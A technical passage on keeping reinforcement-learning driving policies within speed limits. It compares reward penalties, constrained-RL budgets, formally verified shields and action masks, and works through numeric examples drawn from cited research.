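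Some designers reward the policy for staying close to a desired speed. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes one such reward, which subtracts the difference between actual and desired speed, divided by the desired speed. If the desired speed is the 25 m/s limit, the policy loses 0.2 points a second at either 30 m/s or 20 m/s. It then loses 1.0 point by speeding past the lorry and 4.0 points by following it, so this reward still favours speeding.

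Jaeger and colleagues avoid this by multiplying instead of subtracting. Their reward at each step is

r = RC × (p₁ × p₂ × …) − T

where RC is the percentage of the route completed in that step, each p is a factor between 0 and 1 that falls when the car breaks a rule, and T is a penalty for ending the run with a collision or at a red light. The speeding factor is 1 up to the limit and falls in a straight line to zero at 8 km/h above it. Driving at 91 km/h in a 90 km/h zone therefore cuts the reward by about 12 per cent.

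In the lorry example, the car would exceed the limit by 18 km/h for 150 metres and earn nothing for that stretch. It could not earn that reward later, because each stretch of the route counts only once. Following the lorry would delay the reward for the rest of the route, but the car would still collect it. Keeping to the limit therefore has the higher return, both without discounting and with the discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second that Jaeger and colleagues use. They treat the limit as a soft rule that the car may break to avoid a collision.

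### Budgets instead of penalties

Constrained reinforcement learning lets the designer set a maximum amount of speeding instead of a penalty for it. Training maximises the average return J_R subject to J_C ≤ d, where J_C is the average cost (here, the share of driving time spent speeding) and d is the maximum allowed.

A common way to solve this problem is to combine the two goals into a single expression, called the Lagrangian:

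L = J_R − λ(J_C − d)

The multiplier λ acts as a penalty for speeding. Training alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and adjusting λ by the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

where η is a small step size. If the car speeds more than the budget allows, λ rises. If it speeds less, λ falls, but never below zero. The designer does not need to work out in advance what penalty would stop the car from speeding past lorries, because λ keeps rising until the average cost is within the budget.

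The multiplier can swing up and down instead of settling. Suppose the budget is 1 per cent of driving time, η is 0.05, and steady speeding earns 0.2 points a second. For simplicity, assume the policy adapts fully after each update, so it always speeds when λ is below 0.2 and never speeds when λ is above it. Starting from zero, λ rises by 0.0495 at each update and passes 0.2 at the fifth. The car stops speeding, and λ then falls by only 0.0005 at each update. After about 95 more updates, λ drops below 0.2, the car speeds constantly until the next update, and the cycle begins again.

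Averaged over the whole of training, this car speeds about 1 per cent of the time, as the budget allows, but each version of the policy speeds either always or never. A designer who stopped training at the wrong moment would get a car that always speeds.

A real network changes gradually, which makes the multiplier overshoot. If the policy took ten more updates to stop speeding, λ would climb to about 0.74 and take nearly 1,100 updates to fall back to 0.2. During that time the policy could become too cautious. A smaller step size reduces the swings but slows training. A budget of zero would not help, because λ could then rise but never fall.

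A policy that exactly meets its budget may still break the limit, because the budget is an average. One per cent of a ten-minute trip is six seconds, which is long enough to speed past the lorry. Training pushes the policy towards the highest reward within the budget, so the policy tends to use those seconds where speeding adds the most reward. The average also covers many trips, so 99 lawful trips and one trip of constant speeding would meet the same budget.

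The velocity tasks in the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark create the same conflict for simulated walking robots. Running faster earns more reward, but each step above a speed threshold adds to a separate cost. An algorithm that ignores the cost gets no training signal to slow down. A constrained algorithm has to give up some reward, but it can still exceed the threshold on some steps if its cost limit is above zero.

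A program can also apply the budget to each decision. Zheng and Gu (2024) train two cars this way in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Bilevel Optimization in Autonomous Driving*. One car chooses first and the other responds. For every combination of actions, each car learns a Q-value, which estimates future reward, and a second value, which estimates future cost. The car then chooses the action with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is within the budget.

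This works like a mask, except that the car learns from experience which actions to exclude. Zheng and Gu report that their two algorithms beat several established methods on reward and safety in merging, roundabout, intersection and racetrack scenarios. They describe the chosen actions as guaranteed to be safe, but the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the learned cost estimate, so the car can still speed if the estimate for "faster" is too low.

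### Speed limits in large trained policies

The largest driving policies of this kind learn mainly through self-play, in which copies of one policy control all the vehicles in a simulation. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained on 1.6 billion km of driving in a simulator called GIGAFLOW. The paper's summary of the reward lists incentives to reach a goal, avoid collisions and keep to the lane, and penalties for running red lights or stop signs and for harsh acceleration. It does not mention a speed limit.

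The policy scored 93.8 out of 100 on nuPlan, a benchmark based on recorded city driving, beating the previous best of 92.2. Speed-limit compliance makes up a quarter of the weighted part of that score. A policy perfect in every other respect could reach 93.8 with a compliance score of only about 75, so the overall score does not show how well the policy kept to speed limits.

GIGAFLOW gives each simulated driver randomly chosen reward weights, which the policy observes, so the finished policy can imitate many driving styles without retraining. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that reducing the weight for red lights made the policy more likely to run them. An observable weight for speeding would give an operator similar control, but the operator could also use it to weaken the rule.

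In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried a similar approach on a map of Tartu in Estonia. Their reward does not penalise speeding and the policy does not observe the speed limit, so the policy cannot learn the limit. In a test on recorded American traffic, their better policy covered 120 per cent of the distance the human drivers had. This suggests that it drove faster than they did, although the test did not measure speeding.

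Their policy did learn some traffic rules without a specific reward for them. In 128 test scenarios where it had to change lanes before a turn, it turned from the wrong lane only once. But when they hid the stop lines from the policy in 63 scenarios, its behaviour at the junction changed in only one. It gave way when it needed to avoid another car, rather than because of the line. Sisask and colleagues found the same pattern in recordings of 117 stop-sign violations. In 62 per cent of them, there was no other vehicle the car needed to consider.

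A policy trained this way would probably slow down where speed leads to collisions and exceed the limit on an empty road. A designer who wants the car to obey the limit there too has to include the limit in the reward.

The CaRL policy does have a speed-limit term, and Jaeger and colleagues report how well it complied in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios. The table gives scores out of 100 for tests in which the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements. PDM-Closed is a planner built from hand-written rules, and GC-PGP is one trained to imitate human drivers.

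| Driver | Speed-limit score | Route completion |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 99.8 | 92.1 |
| GC-PGP | 99.3 | 60.2 |
| CaRL | 98.7 | 94.4 |
| CaRL, tuned for nuPlan | 98.4 | 96.1 |
| Recorded human drivers | 95.9 | 99.3 |

CaRL kept to the limit better than the human drivers. Jaeger and colleagues note that people often exceed the limit slightly on purpose to make faster progress. The hand-written planner scored higher still for keeping to the limit, although it completed less of the route than CaRL. A speed-limit score is hard to interpret alone because a car that makes little progress, as GC-PGP did, has few chances to speed.

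These results are good evidence that a penalty can produce high compliance in simulation. But they come from 15-second scenarios, and Jaeger and colleagues did not consider problems specific to high-speed highway driving.

### Rewards that prefer the wrong trip

Learning from reward works only as well as the reward, and Knox and colleagues found serious faults in the rewards that driving researchers were using. They reviewed 19 publications and examined ten in detail. One of their tests compares a car that drives successfully until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nearly everyone would prefer the car to stay parked. Seven of the nine rewards they could test gave the crash a higher score.

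They then calculated how often a car could crash before leaving it parked would earn more than driving it under each of the two remaining rewards. The lower of the two crash rates was still about 2,000 times their estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17.

Designers can apply the same kind of test to speeding. The lorry example compares a lawful trip with an unlawful one. With a penalty of 0.3 and no discounting of future rewards, the unlawful trip earns more total reward. A designer who looked only at steady speeding would miss this problem.

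Many designers choose their weights by training a policy, watching it drive and adjusting the reward until the behaviour looks right. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way. The resulting weights may suit only the tested situations and the particular learning algorithm. For instance, a penalty that prevented speeding on an empty test road might fail when the car first met a slow lorry. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that good driving also depends on the region, the weather and the type of road, which makes it harder to find one set of weights that works everywhere.

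Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every part of the reward in money, so the designer can add the parts without inventing weights. Speeding past the lorry saves about five seconds, worth roughly 4 cents to a passenger who values time at $30 an hour. A 1 per cent chance of a $200 fine costs $2 on average, so speeding is not worth it. On an empty road, however, driving 180 km at 30 m/s instead of 25 saves 20 minutes, worth $10. If the chance of a fine were the same and the designer counted no other harm, speeding all the way would earn more reward, because the offence has a price but is not forbidden.

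One objection to such tests is that a realistic penalty for crashing would stop the policy from learning at all, because an untrained policy crashes so often that its best option would be to stay parked. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the policy improves. The MILER team similarly raised the penalties for collisions and unsafe speeds over the first 2 per cent of training, so that the policy would not settle on standing still.

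Jaeger and colleagues favour a simpler reward. They found that an older reward, which summed separate terms for speed, position and direction, sometimes taught a car to wait at green lights. The car earned full marks for standing still at a red light, so it could collect points easily by waiting for the next one. Their reward has a fixed total of 100 points for completing the route, which removes the incentive to wait. With large training batches, the average driving score was 38 out of 100, compared with 2 for the older reward.

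Yet Jaeger and colleagues' reward would also fail the parked-car test. A car that crashes halfway along the route gets about 50 points for progress and loses 1 for the crash, whereas a parked car gets nothing. They designed the reward so that the best possible trip, with no offences, gets the highest score, and they kept the crash penalty small so that the policy would not learn to avoid driving. This is reasonable if training gets close to that best trip. Knox and colleagues' test matters more when the policy still makes mistakes, because the reward then determines which mistakes the policy learns to make.

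A simple reward is not always the best choice. Jaeger and colleagues raised their nuPlan score from 91.3 to 93.9 by summing the reward terms for speed, comfort and distance from other cars instead of multiplying them, and by doubling the training. They do not recommend this version in general, because in early tests it made the policy worse in CARLA, the other simulator they used.

With GIGAFLOW's random weights, no one has to find one correct set before training, but someone still has to choose the range of weights. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) argues that this only moves the design work from the reward to the choice of range. No choice of weights closes a loophole in the rule itself. In the Tartu simulator, the penalty for running a red light applied only when a car crossed a line painted across its own lane. The policy sometimes drove around the line through the oncoming lane, which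 accounted for about 16 per cent of the 110 traffic-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected. Similarly, if a speed penalty applied only at certain points on the road, the car could brake for each point and speed in between.

Another option is to add recordings of human drivers, so that the reward does not have to describe every aspect of good driving. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) tested this with policies trained on 100 maps. Adding 30 minutes of human driving cut the rate of at-fault collisions from 28.9 to 16.8 per cent in one type of simulated traffic. But human driving may be a poor model for obeying speed limits, since the recorded drivers in nuPlan had a lower speed-limit score than CaRL. A policy that copied them closely could also learn to speed.

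## The case for a shield, and how a speed mask relates to one

A policy trained with a penalty can learn to brake before a lower limit, but training doesn't guarantee that it always will. A mask can give that guarantee, provided someone has worked out which actions to remove and when. For a falling limit, that depends on the brakes, the distance to the sign and the time between decisions. Supporters of shields want a program to work this out from a rule and a model of the car, both supplied by the designer. For every state in the model, the program finds the actions that still leave a way to keep the rule.

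### Solving a game before the car drives

Formal-methods researchers first proposed shields for correcting other kinds of software while it runs. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted the idea to reinforcement learning. They start from a specification in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic, such as G for "always" and X for "at the next step". A speed limit becomes

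G(speed ≤ limit)

and it is among the driving rules they give as examples. Their method covers safety specifications, which forbid something, so that any violation shows up after a finite time. "Never speed" is a safety specification. "Eventually arrive" is not, because a car that has not arrived yet still might.

The method also needs an abstraction, a simplified finite-state model of the car and its surroundings. The abstraction doesn't need rewards or probabilities, and it can leave out anything irrelevant to the rule. However, it must allow for everything the real car and its surroundings might do.

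A program then combines the specification and the abstraction into a game. The car picks actions, the environment picks any outcome that the abstraction allows, and the car loses if it ever breaks the rule. To solve the game, the program discards every state that breaks the rule. It then discards each state in which every action could lead to a discarded state, and repeats this step until there are no more states to discard. The remaining states form the winning region. The shield allows an action only if it keeps the car in that region whatever the environment does.

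Suppose a car with set-points of 20, 25 and 30 m/s is approaching a sign that lowers the limit from 30 to 20 m/s. To keep the game small, divide the road into segments, and let each decision move the car one segment and its set-point at most one step. The program first discards 25 and 30 m/s past the sign. It then discards 30 m/s in the last segment before the sign, because even "slower" would bring the car past the sign at 25. Every other state survives, and the shield allows these speed actions:

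| Position | At 20 m/s | At 25 m/s | At 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three segments before the sign | hold, faster | slower, hold, faster | slower, hold |
| Two segments before | hold, faster | slower, hold | slower |
| One segment before | hold | slower | none |
| Past the sign | hold | none | none |

A car that starts anywhere else never enters a state marked "none". Two segments before the sign, the shield forces a car at 30 m/s to slow down, although that speed is still legal there.

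Alshiekh and colleagues work through a larger game in which a hot-water tank must never overflow. The tank holds 100 litres, and its valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and must stay open for at least three seconds. From these facts the program calculates that the valve must not open when the level is above 93 litres, so the designer doesn't have to work out that limit by hand.

They prove that, as long as the abstraction is accurate, the system never breaks the rule and never runs out of allowed actions. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, meaning that it removes an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then produce a violation. If the real system does something that the abstraction excludes, neither proof applies.

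### Before or after the policy

A shield placed before the policy gives it a list of safe actions to choose from, as an action mask does, so a mask is one way to apply a shield. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this in small grid worlds. Its software generates a model of the world, computes the shield once before training, and then trains the policy with a standard masking algorithm. A particular mask is a shield only if the actions it allows always leave a way to keep the rule.

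A shield placed after the policy lets the policy choose any action and replaces that action only if it is unsafe. This works even with a finished policy that was not designed for a shield. The policy can also rank the actions, and the shield then takes the first safe one. The emergency-vehicle program of Niu and colleagues works in much the same way, falling back on the next-best action.

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two options for what a policy learns when the shield replaces an unsafe choice during training. The program can punish the unsafe choice, so that the policy learns to avoid it without ever carrying it out, or it can credit that choice with the reward the replacement earned. Highway-env's clamp uses the second option, since a policy that picks "faster" at the top set-point receives the reward for "hold". With either option, the trained policy may still pick unsafe actions,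 so the shield has to stay in place after training.

A learning algorithm that provably converges in an ordinary environment also converges with a shield, as long as the shield and the environment together behave like one fixed environment. Alshiekh and colleagues derive two conditions from this. The learner must see the shield's internal state as well as the environment's, and if the shield replaces an action with one that the policy did not propose, it must choose the replacement with probabilities that do not change over time.

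Suppose a rule gives drivers five seconds to slow down after a digital sign changes. The shield then needs a countdown as part of its internal state. It might allow "hold" at 30 m/s with five seconds left but forbid it with one second left. If the policy's input did not include the countdown, the same action would sometimes be available and sometimes not in what appeared to be the same state.

A plain speed limit needs no countdown, so the ordinary state is enough if it includes the speed, the limit and the distance to the next sign. The result only preserves an existing convergence guarantee, and policies based on neural networks, such as a DQN, generally have none.

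### One safe decision at a time

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give a more general description that also covers continuous speeds and accelerations. Its central part is a safety function φ(s, a), which equals 1 if a program can verify that action a is safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. The verified actions form the provably safe action set:

A_φ(s) = {a : φ(s, a) = 1}

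This set may leave out some safe actions that the program could not verify, but it must never include an unsafe one. An action is verified if every state it could lead to obeys the rule and has at least one verified action.

A short induction proves that this keeps the system safe. The car starts in a state with a verified action. Any verified action leads to a state that obeys the rule and also has a verified action, so the same reasoning applies at every later step. The proof holds for any policy, even an untrained or badly trained one.

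The definition seems to require checking the whole future, since each state must have a safe action that leads to another state with a safe action, and so on. One way to avoid this is to find a control-invariant set, in which every state has an action that keeps the system inside the set. If every state in the set obeys the rule, the program only has to check that the next state is in the set. Another way is to plan a fixed number of steps ahead and check that the plan ends in such a set.

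Krasowski and colleagues sort the methods of enforcement into three groups:

- Action replacement executes a different, verified action when the chosen one fails the check. The substitute can be a random safe action or a fixed fallback action.
- Action projection executes the verified action closest to the chosen one.
- Action masking lets the policy choose only from verified actions.

The methods can produce quite different driving. In the earlier example, the car is traveling at 28 m/s under a limit of 30 m/s. Its full acceleration range is −5 to 5 m/s², but only −5 to 2 m/s² is safe. The table shows what the car does when the policy requests an unsafe or a safe acceleration.

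| Method | Policy requests 4 m/s² | Policy requests 1 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement with "hold" | 0 | 1 |
| Replacement with a random safe action | anything from −5 to 2 | 1 |
| Projection | 2 | 1 |
| Masking by rescaling the range | 1.3 | −0.8 |

Projection here is the same as clipping, and it makes a randomly exploring car reach the limit unusually often. Rescaling also shifts requests that were already safe, which makes the car brake.

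Krasowski and colleagues propose rescaling only when the safe range has the same centre as the full range. A speed limit cuts off only the top of the range, so a centred range at 28 m/s would run from −2 to 2 m/s² and exclude hard braking. At 30 m/s it would shrink to zero, and the car could only hold its speed. An off-centre range, as in the table, avoids this.

### When a speed mask is a shield

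Take a constant limit of 30 m/s and a car that can always hold its speed. The states with a speed of at most 30 m/s form a control-invariant set, because "hold" keeps the car in it. The safety function is then one line of arithmetic: an action passes if

v + aΔt ≤ 30

where v is the speed, a the acceleration and Δt the time until the next decision. With constant acceleration, the speed moves in only one direction between decisions, so a check at the end covers the whole interval. A mask that applies this test is a shield. It has a specification and a model, and the induction proves that it works. It is also as permissive as a shield can be, since it blocks only actions that would themselves break the limit.

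A mask that checks only the current speed can let the car exceed the limit. If it blocks acceleration only once the car has reached 30 m/s, it still allows acceleration at 29 m/s. A car that then accelerates at 2 m/s² for one second reaches 31 m/s. The mask then blocks acceleration but still allows "hold", so the car could stay at 31 m/s for the rest of the trip. Deciding five times a second would reduce the largest possible overshoot to 0.4 m/s but not eliminate it.

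With highway-env's default settings, the speed never passes the set-point, so checking the set-point is enough. For a constant limit of 30 m/s, the simulator's mask and clamp are therefore both shields, with the mask placed before the policy and the clamp after it.

The simple test fails if the car cannot stop accelerating at once. For example, Hu and colleagues' merging car gains another 1.8 m/s while it eases off from full acceleration. In a 20 m/s zone, that car at full acceleration is in the control-invariant set only up to 18.2 m/s, so the shield has to check speed and acceleration together.

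If hills and gusts of wind can add up to 0.5 m/s in a second, "hold" no longer guarantees that a car at 30 m/s stays within the limit. The set is still control-invariant if the car can brake harder than that, but the test must assume the full 0.5 m/s gain and require v + aΔt + 0.5 ≤ 30. The car may then hold its speed only at 29.5 m/s or below. Speedometer error calls for a similar margin, and Krasowski and colleagues note that the guarantee depends on observing the state to within a known error.

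### A limit that falls ahead

Suppose the limit drops from 30 to 20 m/s at a sign, and the car brakes at 2 m/s². The distance it needs is

(30² − 20²) / (2 × 2) = 125 metres

If the car must wait one second for its next decision, it travels another 30 metres before it can brake, so the last point where it can safely choose "hold" at 30 m/s is 155 metres before the sign. If a mask acts only at the sign, the car exceeds the limit for the next five seconds and 125 metres, even if the mask immediately removes every action except braking.

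The control-invariant set now depends on position as well as speed. At a distance d before the sign, a car braking at rate b can still comply if

v² ≤ 20² + 2bd

The table gives the highest such speed for braking at 2 m/s².

| Distance to the sign | Highest speed in the set |
|---|---|
| 125 m or more | 30.0 m/s |
| 100 m | 28.3 m/s |
| 50 m | 24.5 m/s |
| 25 m | 22.4 m/s |
| 0 m | 20.0 m/s |

A mask becomes a shield for this road if it calculates where each action would put the car one second later and removes any action that would make the car too fast at that point. The formula already describes the winning region, so the mask does not need to solve a game while driving. It does need a measure of how well the car can brake, and it must receive the next speed limit at least 155 metres before that limit begins.

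The guarantee can fail if the shield overestimates how hard the car can brake. If the shield assumes a deceleration of 8 m/s², it lets the car wait to brake until 31 metres before the sign. If the road is wet and the car can slow at only 4 m/s², it passes the sign at about 25.5 m/s.

A pessimistic estimate of a car's braking adds very little delay. A car that could brake at 8 m/s² but starts 125 metres before the sign and brakes at 2 m/s² reaches the sign only about 0.6 seconds later than it could have. A cautious model is therefore a good choice for enforcing a speed limit alone, but the trade-off changes when the shield must also account for other drivers.

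### Adding the other cars

A car can keep to the speed limit by controlling only itself, but avoiding collisions is harder because it also depends on other road users. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, Krasowski, Wang and Althoff (2020) built a shield against collisions, which they call a safety layer. Their policy can change lane to the left or right or stay in its lane. The fallback is a fourth action, a cruise control with its own safety proof.

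The layer first predicts the occupancy of every nearby vehicle, meaning all the road space the vehicle could reach given its physical limits and certain traffic rules, such as not reversing on a motorway. This area is much larger than the vehicle's most likely path. A car travelling at 25 m/s that can brake at 11.5 m/s² could stop within about 27 metres, or it could hold its speed and cover 67.5 metres in the next 2.7 seconds. The prediction has to include both possibilities and everything in between.

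Next, the layer generates a path of up to 2.7 seconds for each of the policy's actions and adds a full-braking manoeuvre at the end. The car never carries out this manoeuvre, which is there to show that the car could still stay safe when the path ends. If the car's path overlaps a predicted occupancy at any time, the layer marks the action as unsafe and removes it from the mask. If no action passes, the cruise control takes over.

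The layer, like the falling-limit test, depends on the assumed brakes. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff calculate the safe distance behind another car as

(v_f² − v_l²) / (2a) + v_f × t

where v_f is the speed of the following car, v_l that of the leading car, a the maximum braking of both, and t the reaction time. They set a to 11.5 m/s² and t to 0.32 seconds. A car at 30 m/s behind one at 25 then needs a gap of 21.6 metres. With braking of 8 m/s² it would need 26.8.

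They trained and tested policies on recordings of German motorway traffic. In the test scenarios, policies without the layer caused collisions in 0.8 or 1.3 per cent of cases, depending on the type of network, and policies trained and tested with the layer caused none. These figures exclude collisions that were not the policy's fault, such as a recorded car hitting the policy's car from behind. This restriction, known as legal safety, is common because no shield can stop another driver from causing a crash.

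The shielded policies were safer, but they reached their goal in only 75 or 87 per cent of the test scenarios, compared with 95 or 97 per cent without the safety layer. Their average speeds were almost the same as those of the human drivers, but in dense traffic the predicted occupancies left them little room to change lanes. Each training step took 5.46 seconds instead of 0.112 because the layer had to check every action, not just the chosen one. Although the shielded policies needed only a third as many steps, training took about 16 times as long overall.

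That layer contains no speed limit, but a later version for city streets does. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets* (Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff, 2022), a state counts as safe only if the car is far enough from every vehicle ahead and its speed satisfies v ≤ v_max, the legal limit. The layer checks each of 63 driving actions together with an emergency plan, either braking to a standstill or accelerating out of the junction and then braking. The speed condition applies to the emergency plan too, so accelerating out of the junction does not count as safe if it would break the limit.

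With all the safety checks, the city policies caused no collisions but reached their goal in only 25 to 30 per cent of test scenarios. Without the checks, policies collided in 1.4 to 7.2 per cent of scenarios and reached their goal in 44 to 75 per cent. Most of the drop in goals reached came from the checks at junctions. With only the checks for following and changing lanes, policies reached their goal in 55 to 76 per cent of scenarios, although they still collided in 2 to 5 per cent. The speed condition is part of these lane checks, so there is no sign that it contributed much to the drop.

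### Allowing a small risk

A shield that guards against every possible movement by other vehicles may leave no action available on a crowded road. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a shield designed to keep the rule with high probability instead of certainty. Its model includes probabilities for events such as the movements of other vehicles. A program uses them to calculate the risk of each critical decision, and the shield acts on that risk.

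The obvious design is to block every action whose risk exceeds a fixed threshold, but in a dangerous situation that could block all of them. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, compare each action with the safest one available. They allow action a if

δ × risk(a) ≤ lowest risk

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strict the shield is. Suppose three actions carry collision risks of 2, 3 and 10 per cent, and δ is 0.5. The shield allows the first two, since half of 3 per cent is below 2, and blocks the third. A fixed threshold of 1 per cent would have left the car with no action at all.

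For a speed limit, this flexibility disappears. If the car has an action with no risk of speeding, such as braking early enough, the right-hand side of the inequality is zero. Then, for any δ above zero, only actions with zero risk pass, so the shield is as strict as an ordinary one.

Könighofer and colleagues calculate risks only over a limited number of future steps. Over an unlimited drive, the chance of an eventual violation is often 100 per cent whatever the vehicle does next, so comparing the risks of different actions would not help the shield. But a short horizon can end before a sign that the car already needs to brake for. With a horizon of three one-second decisions, holding 30 m/s appears safe 100 metres before a 20 m/s zone, although the car can no longer slow down in time by braking at 2 m/s².

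Longer horizons take more computation. In a two-player version of the game Snake, Könighofer and colleagues computed the shield during play, while the snake moved along a corridor towards its next decision. Looking up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second, but the time grew exponentially with the horizon. In a similar setting, Jansen and colleagues had needed about six hours to compute a shield with a 10-step horizon in advance.

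Both methods require someone to supply the probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that uses a learned model and accounts for the model's uncertainty. Under certain assumptions, it keeps the real system safe with high confidence throughout training. The shield becomes less restrictive as the model improves with more data.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), whose method also learns its model from data, includes a test with a speed limit. A simulated vehicle must reach a goal on a straight road without exceeding a speed of 0.1, in the simulator's units. With the published settings the limit never matters, so the test isn't direct evidence about enforcing a speed limit. The vehicle must also stay within 4 units of its starting point, and its speed can change by only 0.002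 per step. Ignoring noise, a vehicle at full throttle reaches the boundary at a speed of about 0.04. Even accelerating from one end of the road to the other would bring it only to about 0.06.

### Limits that change during the drive

An ordinary shield enforces only the specification it was built for, but a car may meet a dozen different speed limits on one trip. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) address this by computing one shield in advance for each basic rule and combining the shields as the rules change. At each step, the combined shield starts with the actions that all the relevant shields allow.

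Allowing only the actions that both shields permit is not enough, because rules that are easy to keep separately can conflict. Suppose a road has a minimum speed of 25 m/s that ends 50 metres before a 20 m/s zone. To enter that zone at 20 m/s, a car that brakes at 2 m/s² must have slowed to 24.5 m/s by the point where the minimum ends, which is below the minimum. Farther back, both shields still allow "hold" at 26 m/s, even though the car is heading for a state where they have no action in common. Corsi and colleagues therefore remove such dead ends, then any states that inevitably lead to them, and so on.

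Speed limits alone are simpler to combine. Any speed that is legal under a 20 m/s limit is also legal under a 30 m/s limit, so where both apply, the shield for the lower one is enough. The formula for the falling limit also works for any pair of limits. The new method is more useful when a changing speed limit has to be combined with other rules, such as keeping a distance from parked cars.

Corsi and colleagues tested it on a simulated robot among obstacles that its shield could detect only at close range. The robot never hit one. Computing the basic shields took between 3 and 19 minutes, depending on the level of detail. Combining them took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step, up to five times faster than computing a new shield each time. But this could still take longer than the 0.1-second steps in the robot's model, and a car at 30 m/s would travel 30 metres during each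 second of calculation. The robot also sometimes got stuck. Krasowski and colleagues warn that an overcautious shield could likewise leave a car standing at the roadside forever.

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) instead keeps the rule the same and improves the shield's model. The designer proves safety for any parameter values within certain bounds, and the program tightens those bounds as it gathers observations. A car's shield could start with an assumed braking rate of only 2 m/s². If observations showed that the car could always manage at least 4 m/s², the shield could let it start braking for the 20 m/s zone at 62.5 metres instead of 125. This would correct a pessimistic estimate of braking, but the car would still have to get any new speed limit from another source.

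Corsi and colleagues account for unseen obstacles by treating everything beyond sensor range as unsafe, so the robot must always be able to stay within the area it can see. When the robot gets a new shield, it keeps using the old one until it reaches a state that the new one can handle.

The same idea applies to a speed limit the car has not yet seen. Suppose the lowest limit that could appear is 20 m/s, the car brakes at 2 m/s² and decides once a second, and its camera reads signs from 80 metres away. To be sure of complying, the car must never drive faster than about 24.9 m/s, even where the limit is 30 m/s. With a reliable map that shows limits at least 155 metres ahead, it could drive at the full 30 m/s.

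Digital signs are harder to handle, because the proof by Corsi and colleagues assumes that obstacles do not move, and a digital sign can change after the car has read it. If the limit drops to 20 m/s when the car is 50 metres away and travelling at 30 m/s, braking at 2 m/s² can slow it only to 26.5 m/s by the time it reaches the sign. The designer can make the car approach every digital sign as if it already showed its lowest limit, or write a rule that gives the car time to slow down after a change.

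## Whether blocking actions makes learning faster or better

A correct mask or shield keeps the car within the limit however badly the policy is trained. Supporters of masking often claim that it also speeds up training. The clearest evidence comes from a strategy game in which an untrained policy almost never picks a valid action by chance.

### A game with mostly invalid actions

Huang and Ontañón gave the policy a simple task in μRTS, a small real-time strategy game, where it had to harvest resources and carry them back to base. The policy earned one point for each harvest and one for each delivery, so a score of 40 meant 20 completed trips. A game lasted at most 200 steps.

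Each decision had eight parts, including which square's unit to command, what that unit should do and which square to attack. Usually only two units, the base and one worker, could usefully take orders. A randomly chosen square therefore held one of them 12.5 per cent of the time on a 4×4 map, but only 0.35 per cent on a 24×24 map.

Huang and Ontañón compared masking with penalising each invalid action by 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point. The mask covered only the choice of unit and the choice of target, so a masked policy could still get other parts of an action wrong. They also tested naive masking, described earlier, which leaves the mask out of the updates. Each version trained for 500,000 steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update moves the policy. The table gives average scores over four runs and, in brackets, the share of training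 needed to reach a score of 40.

| Map | Mask | Best penalty | Naive mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40 (8.7%) | 40 (14.3%) | 59.6 (11.7%) |
| 10×10 | 40 (11.1%) | 0.5 (never) | 40 (14.0%) |
| 16×16 | 40 (11.5%) | 1.0 (never) | 40 (30.6%) |
| 24×24 | 40 (18.4%) | 0.5 (never) | 38.5 (49.1%) |

On the smallest map, a penalty of 0.01 matched the mask's score but took about two thirds longer to reach it. The other penalties did worse. A penalty of 1 point, as large as the reward for a harvest, led to a score of zero, apparently because it reduced exploration. A penalty of 0.1 gave an average of exactly 30, which is what three successful runs and one complete failure would produce. With only four runs per setting, a single failure can change the average a lot.

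On the larger maps, the penalised policies learned to avoid invalid actions without learning to do the task. With a penalty of 0.1 on the largest map, they almost never selected an invalid unit, yet they scored only 0.25 points a game. They had presumably learned to give valid units orders that achieved nothing. They found rewards by chance, but took at least 7,000 steps to find the first one on that map, compared with about 350 for the masked policy.

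The naive mask had the highest score on the smallest map, where the policy learned to cross to the other side and harvest extra resources. But on the largest map it needed nearly half of the training period to reach a score of 40, more than twice as long as the correct mask. Its policy also changed much more from one update to the next, which Huang and Ontañón expect to cause trouble in harder tasks. Comparing a badly implemented mask with a penalty could therefore underestimate the benefit of masking.

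### What this predicts for one action in five

Finding a valid action by chance is much easier in highway driving than in the game. When the car is at its top set-point, the speed mask removes one of five meta-actions, so a random choice is valid 80 per cent of the time and an untrained policy needs 1.25 attempts on average to find a valid action. On the largest game map, an untrained policy needs 288 attempts just to find a valid unit.

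The car also receives a reward every second on the highway, so it can learn without first completing a chain of correct decisions. An invalid "faster" isn't always wasted either, because highway-env's clamp makes it act like "hold", which is often sensible.

Even if the mask replaced every choice that the clamp cancels with a useful one, the gain would be little more than 1 per cent of a training run. A car acting at random with only the clamp spends a third of its decisions at each of the three set-points. The clamp cancels one choice in five at the top and bottom set-points, or about 13 per cent of all the car's decisions. A DQN that explores on a tenth of its decisions would make about 270 such choices in a training run of 20,000 decisions.

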